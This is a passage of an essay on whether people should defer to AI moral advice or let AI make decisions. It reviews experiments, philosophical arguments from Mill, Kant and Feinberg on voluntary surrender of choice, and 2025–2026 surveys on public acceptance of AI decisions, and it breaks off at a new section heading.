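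On views like these, an AI's verdict could be right, but it would be a kind of prediction. Suppose that leaving her father is wrong if the woman would disapprove of it after thinking it through with all the facts. The AI might forecast her conclusion better than she could, which would be useful if she had to decide by Friday. But if she did think it through and disagreed, the AI would be mistaken. Or suppose that a rule for allocating homes is fair if the people who live under it would agree to it on fair terms. An AI might accurately predict what they would agree to, but if their actual agreement is what counts, a prediction can't replace it.

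The case for treating an AI's moral judgement as final is strongest if moral realism is true, meaning that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. But the judgement is then also hardest to check. If morality instead depends on people's attitudes or agreement, they can at least compare the AI's judgement with what they come to think, but the AI's judgement isn't final because what is right depends on them.

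### What people do with an AI's moral advice

People say they don't trust AI on moral questions. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person if that does more good overall, and that they distrust utilitarian advisers. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report that people also rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers that gave identical advice. Their own three studies suggest that this distrust doesn't stop people from following the advice.

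In the first study, 189 people in the UK considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the unselfish option, then marked on a 100-point scale what should be done. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants were led to think that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the label made no significant difference to their answers.

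The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot their own questions, saw its advice on the dilemma, and answered again. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless. For example, it told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this chatbot far lower than the good one, but its advice on the dilemma moved their answers about as much. The average change was 18.5 points.

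The third study, with 663 participants, varied the reasons given for the advice. Everyone saw advice to take the selfish option, accompanied by sensible reasons, a neutral summary of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Advice with only the neutral summary moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons persuaded people no more than that. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as nothing in it looks wrong. This resembles the "cognitive surrender" described earlier, except that the advice mostly nudged people and seldom overrode their judgement.

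The third study doesn't show deference as clearly as its authors suggest. The sensible reasons were mostly obvious, such as that the seller would have an extra $100, and the neutral summary also mentioned the higher price. Participants who saw only the recommendation may have thought of the same reasons themselves. A better test would use reasons that people wouldn't have thought of. Krügel and colleagues (2026) did get a similar result with a single dilemma about sacrificing one person for others, in which a short justification made ChatGPT's advice no more persuasive.

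Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that giving reasons did affect how much people followed an AI. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people go along with a group that gives wrong answers. Their 165 participants in Russia, including a control group, judged 18 dilemmas like the one about sacrificing one person. On 12 of them, either a group of actors on a video call or a supposed AI, which was really a set of recorded messages in a robotic voice, gave an answer that went against accepted norms. When the AI gave a sentence or two of philosophical justification, participants conformed about as much as they did to the group, but they conformed significantly less when it gave only an answer.

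People who went along with the group often disagreed in private. In the group condition, 56% of the answers participants spoke aloud differed from those they wrote down privately, compared with under 3% in both AI conditions. The researchers infer that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds. In interviews afterwards, some participants who had followed the AI said the decision was still their own, and one said, "I felt that the authorship was mine."

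The paper's evidence on agency is thin, because it comes from a few quoted interviews and the researchers didn't measure agency. A participant who said she hadn't lost any agency may have followed the AI's argument and agreed with it, in which case she was right, or she may have accepted it because it sounded learned, in which case she had deferred without noticing. The paper's scoring is also hard to interpret, because it counts answers as more conformist the closer they are to a baseline taken from the control group, which had heard no advice.

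All of these experiments measured people's answers within a single session, on dilemmas that someone else had written. They show that moral advice from an AI can change the answers of people who say they distrust it, but not what happens to someone who asks for such advice every week for years.

### Whether practical wisdom withers

Like Mill, Aristotle thought that judgement grows with use. He was concerned with practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. According to *Against Moral Deference* (Yang 2026), the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear that people will exercise this ability less as AI takes over decisions about hiring, loans and the allocation of resources. For Aristotle, using reason well is part of what makes a human life go well, so people would lose something even if the AI decided more fairly than they did.

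Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* makes a similar argument with an everyday example, drawing on Adam Smith. Smith thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it, which also takes practice. The essay has no objection to an AI explaining to a child why the sea is salty. But it argues that when the child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the parent's fumbling answer teaches both parent and child something. This is plausible, though the essay offers no evidence that children learn more from a fumbled answer than from a good one, or that parents who consult an AI stop talking to their children.

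Yang accepts that practical wisdom matters but thinks an AI adviser could strengthen it. On Aristotle's account, a person is responsible for an act only if she controls it and knows what she is doing. Yang argues that an advanced AI might have enough control, but that knowing what matters in a situation takes emotions such as pity and shame. A machine without these emotions can't be responsible for its judgements, so people can't pass responsibility to it. Yang concludes that people will have to stay involved, and that deliberating with the AI will train their practical wisdom.

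The argument is weakest where it claims that people who remain responsible will also stay involved. The housing officer who gets three minutes for each file is formally responsible for every decision she passes. Sliwa's example of the daughter who blames her mother shows that people try to hand over responsibility even when they can't. Responsibility keeps people thinking only if someone holds them to it, for instance by asking the officer to explain a decision to the family in her own words.

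### Advisers that inspire instead of command

An AI might also be designed to make people think. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2025), in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from someone. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she takes his word for it, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. Landes et al. call an AI that issues moral verdicts for people to follow an "authority machine", and one that helps people reach their own conclusions an "inspiration machine". Someone can learn from an inspiration machine even if it is unreliable, because she judges for herself what it points out.

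Landes, Voinea and Uszkai use this distinction to compare other philosophers' designs for artificial moral advisers. An "exhaustive" adviser would make moral decisions for people to follow. An "auxiliary" one would start from values the user had entered, tell her what they implied, and perhaps warn her when she was tired or biased. It would never prompt her to question those values, though, and she might feel that her moral work was finished once she had set it up. They prefer the "Socratic" adviser of Lara and Deckers, which, like the AI that Koralus wants, asks questions instead of giving verdicts.

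Their test is what happens when the adviser is taken away. Someone who had only followed its advice would be no better at judging than before, and might be worse if her skills had weakened from disuse, much as people who rely on satellite navigation learn their way around more slowly. If the adviser had taught her to think, she would keep what she had learned. Professional Go players improved after watching how AI programs play, which gives some reason for hope. But Go players find out whether they have won, while a person whose moral judgement has changed may not be able to tell whether it has improved.

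The designers would need users to take the adviser seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they treat every question as a hint. "Are you sure you want to leave your father?", for example, implies that the user should stay. In the third study by Landes, Francis and Everett, participants who saw sensible reasons said they had rethought their answers more than those who saw none, but their answers shifted no further. This suggests that a Socratic adviser could leave users feeling that they had reasoned their way to a conclusion when they had only accepted it. To test this, researchers could take the adviser away after a few months and ask its users to explain how they would resolve new dilemmas.

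Enoch's argument is also a reason not to use a Socratic adviser everywhere. If an AI could tell that a housing officer was about to treat a family unfairly, and it only asked her questions, the family would suffer for the sake of her education. It would be better for the AI to tell her that the decision looked unfair and why, and to leave the questions for training sessions on old files. The woman deciding about her father has less reason to want a verdict, because he can tell her himself what he would lose if she left, and she may owe it to him to ask.

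## Whether a person may choose to stop deciding

Suppose the woman takes the job abroad and it goes well. After a year she decides to let the AI settle everything important, including where she lives, whether she marries and how often she visits her father. Nobody has pressed or tricked her into this. She has read about the risks and tried the arrangement for three months, and she is happier than when she decided things herself. Unlike Sliwa's Maria, she trusts her own judgement, but she thinks the AI's is better.

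Mill would say that a person who chooses to stop deciding is neglecting abilities that grow only with use. People are allowed to neglect their abilities, though, so her choice could be unwise and still be hers to make. It is harder to say whether anyone may stop her, and whether she still governs her own life after that choice.

### The slavery contract

Philosophers have often approached this question through the extreme case of a person who agrees to become a slave. Mill opposed nearly all interference with people's choices about their own lives, but in the last chapter of *On Liberty* he defended the law's refusal to recognise such an agreement. He argued that society should normally leave a person alone because his choice is evidence that what he chooses is good for him, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself gives up all his later choices in one act, so his remaining a slave is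 no evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

Mill's critics have found his rejection of voluntary slavery hard to square with his view that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, proposes that Mill should have allowed interference only to prevent harm the victim hasn't consented to. On that version, a person would seem free to sell himself into slavery.

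Mill's argument is weaker against the woman's choice than against the slave's, because he objects mainly to the permanence of the contract and she has signed nothing. She could ignore the AI on any morning, so the fact that she keeps following it is still some evidence that the arrangement suits her.

Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that to renounce liberty is "to renounce being a man", because someone whose will has no freedom can no longer do anything morally right or wrong. He also thought a contract to become a slave was empty. A master with absolute authority owes his slave nothing, since anything the slave could claim already belongs to the master.

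The point about morality would apply to the woman even without a contract, but the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gives a good reason to doubt it. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) considers a master who orders a voluntary slave to kill an innocent person. The slave can't excuse himself by saying that he was only an instrument, because his duty not to kill corresponds to the victim's right not to be killed, and he can't give away someone else's right. In the same way, the woman is still answerable for her decisions even if she gives up weighing them, so her father can blame her if she stops visiting him because the AI told her to.

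Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), applies the comparison with slavery to AI. He imagines people who can achieve nothing without AI, and compares them to masters who depend on their slaves for everything. He argues that choosing such a future would not be truly voluntary, and that if we saw people selling themselves into slavery, perhaps without realising it, we would have a duty to stop them. This argument moves too quickly from dependence to slavery. At first, the people he imagines still choose their own goals and so direct the AI, though he adds that AI may later distort those goals. The woman has given up more, because she lets the AI choose her goals, but unlike a slave she could stop tomorrow. Green would also have to show that her consent is uninformed, and we have stipulated that she knows the risks.

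### A right to give up deciding

Feinberg compares a competent adult to a sovereign country. He distinguishes a person's freedom, the number of options open to her, from her autonomy, her right to decide within her own domain. She may use that right to reduce her freedom, for instance by giving away all her money. If other people force her to keep her options open, they protect her freedom but override her right.

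Feinberg thinks a person may even give up the right to decide for themselves. He imagines the Canadian parliament voting unanimously to join the United States, and other countries preventing it with threats. They might say they were protecting Canada's independence, but they would be violating its sovereignty. If adults are sovereign over their own lives, preventing them from giving up this right should count as a violation too.

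He still thinks the law has good reasons, other than protecting slaves from themselves, not to enforce slavery contracts. To enforce one, the state would have to hunt down people who ran away and prosecute anyone who helped them. A willing slave also has little need of a contract, because he can simply obey. Likewise, the woman needs no permission or legal document to do what the AI recommends.

Feinberg's view covers only choices that are voluntary enough and that mainly affect the person who makes them. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg's standard of voluntariness rises with the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of undoing it. A friend could therefore ask the woman hard questions before she began, to make sure that she wasn't depressed or mistaken about what the AI could do. If she passed, the friend would have to let her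 go ahead.

Arneson thinks this gives voluntary choice too much importance. Through luck, a person can have an excellent life without ever choosing carefully, or make a long series of careful choices that all end badly. He argues that an absolute ban on paternalism suits people who choose well but abandons those who choose badly. He also believes that everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of their life, for themselves or for others, and that coercion might be justified when someone fails badly enough at this.

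This argument may support encouraging the woman to follow the AI. If how well people live matters more than whether they chose their lives, a bad chooser who follows a much better judge might fulfil Arneson's duty more fully than one who insists on deciding. A paternalist might then want to push people towards the AI. Arneson would resist this, because he counts autonomy as an important part of a good life and thinks a life spent following other people's orders isn't good. But nobody is forcing the woman. Feinberg's principle protects her more firmly, because it forbids others either to stop her or to make her follow the AI.

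### Kant's book, pastor and doctor

Feinberg's argument is about what other people may do to a person, but Kant (1784), in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, was more concerned with what people do to themselves. He defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and blamed people for it when they lacked courage rather than understanding. He wrote that it is easy to be immature when a book understands things for us, a pastor has a conscience for us, and a doctor judges our diet. People can also use an AI for understanding, moral judgement and advice about diet.

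Kant thought laziness and cowardice kept most adults dependent on other people's judgement, and that their self-appointed guardians encouraged this by exaggerating the danger of independent thought. He expected people to learn to think for themselves after a few mistakes. He allowed that a person might postpone his own enlightenment for a short time, but said that renouncing it altogether trampled on "the sacred rights of mankind".

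In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Smith replies that Kant's account doesn't fit people who defer to a machine that is reliably better than they are. Their dependence comes from a series of individually sound decisions. The woman asked the AI about tax and her salary because it had information on the tax rules and on what other firms paid. She was neither lazy nor afraid. Smith concludes that urging such people to be braver won't cure their dependence.

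He is right about the diagnosis, though Kant saw part of the problem. Kant wrote that someone who has never been allowed to use his own reason becomes truly incapable of using it, so courage alone wouldn't free him quickly. Kant put more hope in the public, which he thought would almost inevitably enlighten itself if people were free to argue in print.

Smith's reply also shows that Kant's remark about falling assumes people would soon walk well enough alone. But someone who stops following a far better judge will keep making more mistakes than if she had continued, however much she practises. Kant's argument must then be that thinking for oneself is worth those mistakes. He believed this, since he held that human beings have a vocation to think freely, but his essay offers little to persuade someone who would rather have better results.

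Kant's strongest argument is about permanence. He asked whether a group of clergymen could bind themselves and their church for ever to an unchangeable creed, and answered that the agreement would be void, because people who can't revise what they have settled can't correct their errors. He would accept a temporary arrangement that people remained free to criticise. Although Kant and Mill start from very different ideas of freedom, both object most strongly to an irreversible surrender.

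### The contented follower

Even if nobody may stop the woman, she might no longer govern her own life. Philosophers have discussed this mostly through Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes. The wife wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and gladly moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, considers those she does form less important than his, and is content with this.

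On procedural accounts, autonomy depends on how people come to hold their preferences, whatever those preferences are. People are autonomous if they can reflect on their motives, revise them, and endorse the result. The Deferential Wife appears to pass Harry Frankfurt's test, because she identifies wholeheartedly with her wish to defer. A woman who has thought carefully about following an AI and is glad that she does appears to pass it too.

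This verdict respects people's choices, but it is more secure when the woman begins than ten years later. A procedural account requires her to be able to reflect on the arrangement and change it. If she has long relied on the AI for her reflections, her approval may show little more than that the AI has never suggested stopping. Her approval may also be what Jon Elster called an adaptive preference, like that of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Someone who finds decisions painful might similarly conclude that deciding was never worth much.

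Marina Oshana rejects purely psychological accounts of autonomy. On her relational account, autonomous people must actually have power and authority over the choices that shape their lives. She argues that slaves lack this power and authority, however they feel about their masters, so a person under another's control isn't autonomous even when content. According to Routledge's description of her book, command over one's own motives isn't enough.

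The two accounts would disagree about the woman if the AI controlled her bank account and her lease and she could not overrule it. She might endorse the arrangement and satisfy the procedural test, but on Oshana's account she would not be autonomous. Oshana's account is harder to apply if she can overrule the AI but never does. She still has the authority, and nobody has taken power from her, but Oshana requires actual power, which she would lack if she had lost the ability to run her own life. Whoever runs the AI would then control a good deal of her life, whether or not they meant to.

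One objection to the relational account is that it is condescending. Uma Narayan describes Sufi women in India who live in relative seclusion, know that it limits their education and movement, and also value the standing it gives them. She warns against treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Oshana accepts that her account is in a sense "perfectionist", meaning roughly that it relies on an ideal of how people should live, but she thinks other values can override our commitment to autonomy. She could therefore say that a person has given up autonomy without calling the choice foolish.

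Andrea Westlund offers a more practical test. She thinks people can be autonomous while accepting a subordinate role, as long as they are answerable to others for their commitment to it. When the woman's father asks why she lets a machine run her life, she passes if she takes the question seriously and gives him her reasons, but fails if she types it into the AI and reads him the answer. She might pass the test this year and fail it in ten years. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, similarly thinks autonomy and deference are easier to reconcile if we see autonomy as extending over time.

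### Binding oneself in advance

People sometimes arrange for others to overrule them, and many of these arrangements seem sensible. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release before the ship is out of danger. Philosophers call such arrangements Ulysses contracts, after his Latin name. Some psychiatric advance directives work the same way. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that when she is manic she will refuse treatment and spend her savings, so while she is well she asks her doctors to treat her even if she objects at the time. Laws differ on how far doctors may follow such a request.

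When a person's earlier and later choices conflict, Feinberg argues that we should follow the more voluntary one. Someone who asks a friend to wake him at five and ignore his protests wants the friend to trust his earlier judgement over his half-asleep one.

The case is much harder if both choices are fully voluntary. Feinberg discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he loses his ideals and begs her to. Years later he does both. Some philosophers would say he has changed so much that his younger self can't bind him. Feinberg disagrees, because promises and remorse make sense only if a person remains the same over time. He thinks the wife has a duty to refuse, though she might rightly break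 her promise if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable.

A Ulysses contract, in which a person arranges in advance for some of her later orders to be ignored, is a poor precedent for letting an AI choose her aims. Odysseus chose where to sail and told his crew what to do, when to stop and which of his later orders to ignore, so he was still directing them when they disobeyed him. A person who tells an AI not to let her email her manager after midnight is doing the same. She is protecting her judgement from a lapse she expects, whereas someone who lets an AI choose her aims isn't expecting a lapse.

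The closest parallel to the Russian would be a woman who ordered her AI to keep making her decisions even if she later asked for them back. Feinberg's reasoning suggests that the order should stand, but Mill would release her from it. Mill's position is stronger here. The Russian knew that he was giving up his land, but she would be consenting to orders without knowing what the AI will tell her to do in twenty years.

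### The vow of obedience

The vow of obedience is a precedent for choosing to stop deciding, because monks and nuns consent to orders they can't foresee. Under Catholic canon law, a novice lives in the community for at least a year and may leave at any time. She then takes temporary vows for at least three years and may leave when they expire. Only after that does she take vows for life, and even then she can ask the Church to release her.

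A nun vows obedience, but her superiors may command only what the order's rules allow. Saint Benedict's sixth-century *Rule*, which many monasteries still follow, requires the abbot to consult the whole community, including its youngest members, on important matters. A monk given an impossible task may explain why he can't do it, although he must try if the abbot insists. Novices hear the entire *Rule* three times in their first year, so they know what they are promising.

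The monk also obeys for a different reason. He thinks obedience itself teaches humility and brings him closer to God, so he needn't believe that the abbot judges better than he does. His surrender expresses his deepest values, and keeping his vow takes effort every day. The woman follows the AI because it gives good answers, and following it takes less effort than deciding.

### Which conditions following an AI meets

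These precedents suggest that surrendering decisions is easiest to defend when the scope is limited and the person knows what she is agreeing to, has a decent alternative and can change her mind later. A psychiatric directive covers a few treatments during a crisis. The vow of obedience covers most of a life, but the Church requires years of trial first and provides a way to leave. A slavery contract has no limit on its scope and provides no way to leave.

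Asking an AI about tax meets all four conditions, but letting it run one's life doesn't clearly meet any of them. An AI will answer questions about almost anything, so its scope has no limit unless the user sets one. She could decide, for instance, to let it choose her pension but not her friends. Users who already ask an AI's permission for everyday decisions don't appear to have set such a limit.

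The woman also has worse information than a novice, because advice about marriage is as hard to check as advice about careers. The novice's *Rule* has stayed the same for centuries, but the company that runs the AI may replace the model every few months, so a year later she may be following a different model from the one she tried out for three months.

For now, a woman who lets an AI decide for her has a real alternative, because she can decide for herself or ask people she trusts. She could lose that alternative even if no one forbade it. Arneson, in a passage that Feinberg quotes, reads Mill as doubting how voluntary a Mormon woman's polygamous marriage could be if her society offered her only that or no marriage at all. If lenders and employers came to distrust anyone who hadn't consulted an AI, the choice to let one decide would become less voluntary too.

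Surrender is revocable only if the person can undo it in practice. This looks like the easiest condition to meet, because the woman only has to close an app, whereas a nun who wants to leave after her final vows has to apply to the Church. After ten years, though, the woman may have lost the habit of deciding. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, mention theories on which a society that gives up too much decision-making loses the skills and institutions it would need to reclaim it. Something similar could happen to one person, especially if her friends had grown used to her not asking them for advice.

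She may also never consider it. If she had doubts, she would probably ask the AI whether to keep following it, and even an honest answer would be another judgement for her to accept. Temporary vows handle this better because they expire unless the nun renews them, whereas the woman's arrangement continues until she ends it. She could copy the nuns by using the AI for eleven months and deciding everything herself in the twelfth. If she then chose to return to it, we would have much better evidence that the arrangement suited her, and she would have kept some practice at managing without it.

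Her choice seems defensible with safeguards like these, but it is hers to make even without them. Her friends may argue with her, and the company that sells the AI should make it easy for her to stop using it, but Feinberg seems right that nobody may force her to decide.

### Giving up decisions that belong to other people

None of this applies to a housing officer who would also like to stop deciding. Mill thought people should be free to do as they like in their own concerns, but not "in acting for another". Smith draws a similar distinction. When people decide their own affairs, they may weigh the value of taking part for themselves, and the woman may conclude that it matters less to her than good results. When an official decides for others, the reason for keeping a human judgement is that the people affected have a claim to a decision by an office that can answer for it. In a court,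 Smith says, that claim "belongs to the litigant, not the judge".

A judge therefore can't give up deciding, however free and informed her choice, because she would be giving away something that isn't hers. Feinberg's murderous slave failed to escape his duty for the same reason.

Kant was less strict about people in official posts. He thought an army officer on duty must obey his superiors and a clergyman must teach his church's doctrine, as long as both could publish their criticisms as private scholars. By that standard, a housing officer who applied the AI's verdicts at work and published articles against them would count as mature. But her articles would not help a family that wanted someone to answer for the decision to refuse them.

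Smith believes his distinction resolves an apparent conflict between accuracy and judicial independence. A judge may use a machine's analysis, but she must adopt it and "not merely sign it". Adopting it presumably means understanding the reasons well enough to defend them as her own. An officer with three minutes for each file can only sign. Giving her more time would solve the problem as long as she can follow the AI's reasoning. If the AI becomes so much better that she can't, the conflict will return, because she will have to choose between an accurate decision she can only sign and a less accurate one she can adopt.

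Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives another reason for keeping a person in charge. She argues that judges, doctors or citizens who outsource high-stakes decisions to an AI risk degrading their own dignity and that of the people they decide about, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument is harder to accept when the AI's conclusions are better. A family that an officer would wrongly have refused might think that getting a flat did more for its dignity than having the officer consider its case.

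If the claim belongs to the family, the family can presumably waive it. A council could offer each applicant a choice between a decision by the AI today and one by an officer in three weeks, though the choice wouldn't be real if the officer's queue took two years. A waiver would also affect other families competing for the same flats, because an officer can't give a flat the AI has already allocated to a family that chose to wait.

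## Who accepts AI decisions and who objects

Most people now use AI, but in surveys from 2025 and 2026, those who would give it the last word on serious decisions are nearly always a minority, and often a tiny one.

### Using AI, trusting it and letting it decide

Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026 for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. They found that 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, but only 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Fewer than 10% would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. When Rutgers researchers asked people in New Jersey about the same five decisions a year earlier, the share was 7% to 9%, according to ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025).

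Some people who would not let AI make the final decision would still let it help. In the 2026 survey, 34% would allow it to assist with hiring and 26% with parole. But between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved.

Trust also depends on the task. In YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026), a spring survey of 1,099 American adults, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. Like the philosophers who worry about moral deference, people seem to treat moral questions differently from factual ones.

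In health care, people's use of AI can differ widely from their acceptance of it. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults, 42% were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* (Becker's, 2026) reports that about 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. The headline from SSRS (2026), which ran the poll, limits that figure to people who use AI. These answers can be consistent, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash chose to ask and can ignore the reply, but she has no such control over an AI that her doctor uses.

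### Attitudes to particular decisions

The table also includes two other American polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March 2026, and Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 adults in 2025.

| What the AI would do | Poll | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read medical scans alone, if proven more accurate than a person | Quinnipiac University Poll | 3% | 14% want a person alone, 81% want both |
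| Make the final call on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | Rutgers University | Under 10% | 45–54% want no AI involved |
| Be their direct supervisor at work | Quinnipiac University Poll | 15% | 80% |
| Have any role in decisions about governing the country | Pew Research Center | 27% | 60% |
| Have any role in choosing jurors | Pew Research Center | 33% | 47% |

Most people accept AI that searches or predicts but leaves the decision to someone else. In Pew Research Center's survey, 74% wanted AI to play at least a small role in weather forecasting and 70% in looking for fraud in benefit claims. Residents might therefore accept an AI that flags suspicious housing claims but object to one that refuses them. The two systems could differ less than residents expect if officers rarely look beyond what the AI has flagged.

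The wording of a question can change how many people say they accept AI decisions. Quinnipiac asked whether people would take a job where their "direct supervisor was an AI program" that assigned their tasks and set their schedule, and 80% were unwilling. In June 2026, YouGov asked workers whether they would let AI assign their daily tasks and set their schedule, and only 31% said they definitely would not (*One in five American adults under 30*). Both questions describe the same duties, but only Quinnipiac's calls the AI a supervisor. YouGov also found that 25% would definitely or probably let AI decide on their mortgage or loan without human oversight, well above the Rutgers figure. The Rutgers question included a middle answer, in which AI assists, that probably attracted some people who would otherwise have said yes.

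The question about scans is the most useful of these because it supposes that the AI is better, which removes the worry that it is less accurate than a doctor. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes the answers as a sign of distrust. Some respondents may have doubted the supposed proof that the AI is better, but others may have thought that two readers catch more than one. That is sensible as long as the person can still correct the AI, though in the earlier example of an AI that is right 99% of the time, a person with ordinary alertness made the results slightly worse. Quinnipiac didn't ask who should decide when the two disagree, so the 81% must include both people who want a doctor to be able to overrule the AI and people who only want a doctor to explain what it found.

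Europeans gave an even more lopsided answer to a similar question. According to IE University's *European Tech Insights*, 90% prefer an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. The university surveyed over 3,000 adults in ten countries in October 2025 (*Europe Tilts East*, 2025). Mistakes can't be the reason for rejecting an AI boss that makes none. But people want more from a boss than correct decisions, so we can infer little from this answer about whether they would reject a flawless AI that reads tax returns.

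### When the alternative is a politician

Survey respondents favour AI most when asked to compare it with elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for its regular Global Dialogues series, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. In the organisation's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives.

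The Collective Intelligence Project's figures don't all agree. Its *Democracy and AI* also gives 58% as the share who thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. The word "local" might explain some of the difference, or the 58% may be the trust figure, copied by mistake.

A person can think that AI would choose better policies and still want to vote, just as Darwall can think that a financial expert would choose better pension funds without owing her obedience. Asked a question that more closely tests whether people would give AI the final say, 28% thought an AI should be able to set aside existing rules or overrule the authorities when its calculations pointed to a better result. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) found a similar share years before chatbots became common, so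 some of the support probably reflects dissatisfaction with politicians.

### Choosing an algorithm to divide money

People risk nothing by answering a survey, but in the online experiment in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), a decision affected what participants earned. The 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros and solving a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then put them in pairs, and each participant chose whether a person or an algorithm should divide the pair's tokens. The person was another participant with nothing to gain. The algorithm followed the views of 506 people whom the researchers had asked what a fair division would be.

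Participants chose the algorithm over a person about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected this only where the person might be biased. People tend to favour those who share even trivial tastes, so the researchers introduced possible bias by telling some participants which of two paintings everyone preferred, but this didn't change how often they chose the algorithm. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose a person, though the researchers couldn't show that they expected a better deal.

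Afterwards, participants were slightly happier with people's decisions than with the algorithm's, whatever the division was. They most disliked divisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness, such as one that rewarded effort for some tokens and ignored it for others. The algorithm produced these 13% of the time and people 3%, because the algorithm treated each kind of token separately. In a summary of the research, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022) adds that participants accepted divisions based on principles they didn't share.

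Participants may have preferred the algorithm partly because it drew on the views of 506 people rather than those of one stranger. The stranger couldn't hear anyone's case or explain a decision, so participants who chose the algorithm gave up very little human contact. Still, a majority chose an algorithm for a decision with no objectively correct answer, which counts against the claim that people always object to algorithmic decisions.

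### Efficient government and the feeling of lost control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how people react when a government delegates work to AI. They used principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that it can't fully monitor. They treated citizens as the ultimate principal and expected three problems: people may be unable to understand how the AI decides (a lack of assessability), the government may become dependent on the AI because it no longer has the staff to do the work, and people may have no effective way to contest a decision.

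The analysis covered 1,198 people in the UK. Each read three scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, and for each scenario the researchers randomly picked one of five versions. In the first version, officials did the work slowly and sometimes made mistakes. In the second, AI did it quickly and cheaply. The other three described the same benefits of AI, and each added a paragraph about one of the three problems. After each scenario, participants answered questions about their trust in government, their sense of control and whether the state should use more AI.

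The efficient AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Part of the rise in trust comes from how the researchers measured it, because one of their two statements was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions" and participants had just read about a quicker government. The loss of control is harder to attribute to the study's design, because the scenario mentioned no faults in the AI.

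Naming any of the three problems lowered trust below its level under human officials and had a much larger effect on control. The average sense of lost control was 4.14 when officials did the work, 5.36 when people couldn't contest the AI's decisions, and 5.43 when the government depended on the AI or nobody could understand it. The share who felt a lack of control rose from 45.4% with officials to 81.6% with dependency. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about one of the problems wanted the state to use less AI. Among those who read about officials, 45.4% had wanted more. (The paper gives 45.4% for both results, which may be a coincidence.)

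Wuttke and colleagues describe a danger they call "failure by success". In their account, AI makes a service faster and cheaper, people trust the government more, and the government uses AI more widely. As it does so, staff leave, appeals get harder and citizens begin to notice that nobody can explain or reverse the decisions. Support then falls, but by that time the government may no longer be able to manage without the AI. Early approval would therefore be a poor guide to whether people will still approve when it is too late to stop using it.

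The experiment supports only part of this story, because participants read strongly worded paragraphs about the change rather than living through it. The paragraph on dependency in the tax office described mass layoffs and systematic errors that no remaining official could trace. The one on contesting decisions ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described human officials who made untraceable errors or ignored appeals, so some of the reaction may have been to bad government in general. To test whether people object to permanent dependence on AI even when it works well, researchers could describe an AI that makes almost no mistakes but that nobody could ever replace.

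### Where hypothetical questions mislead

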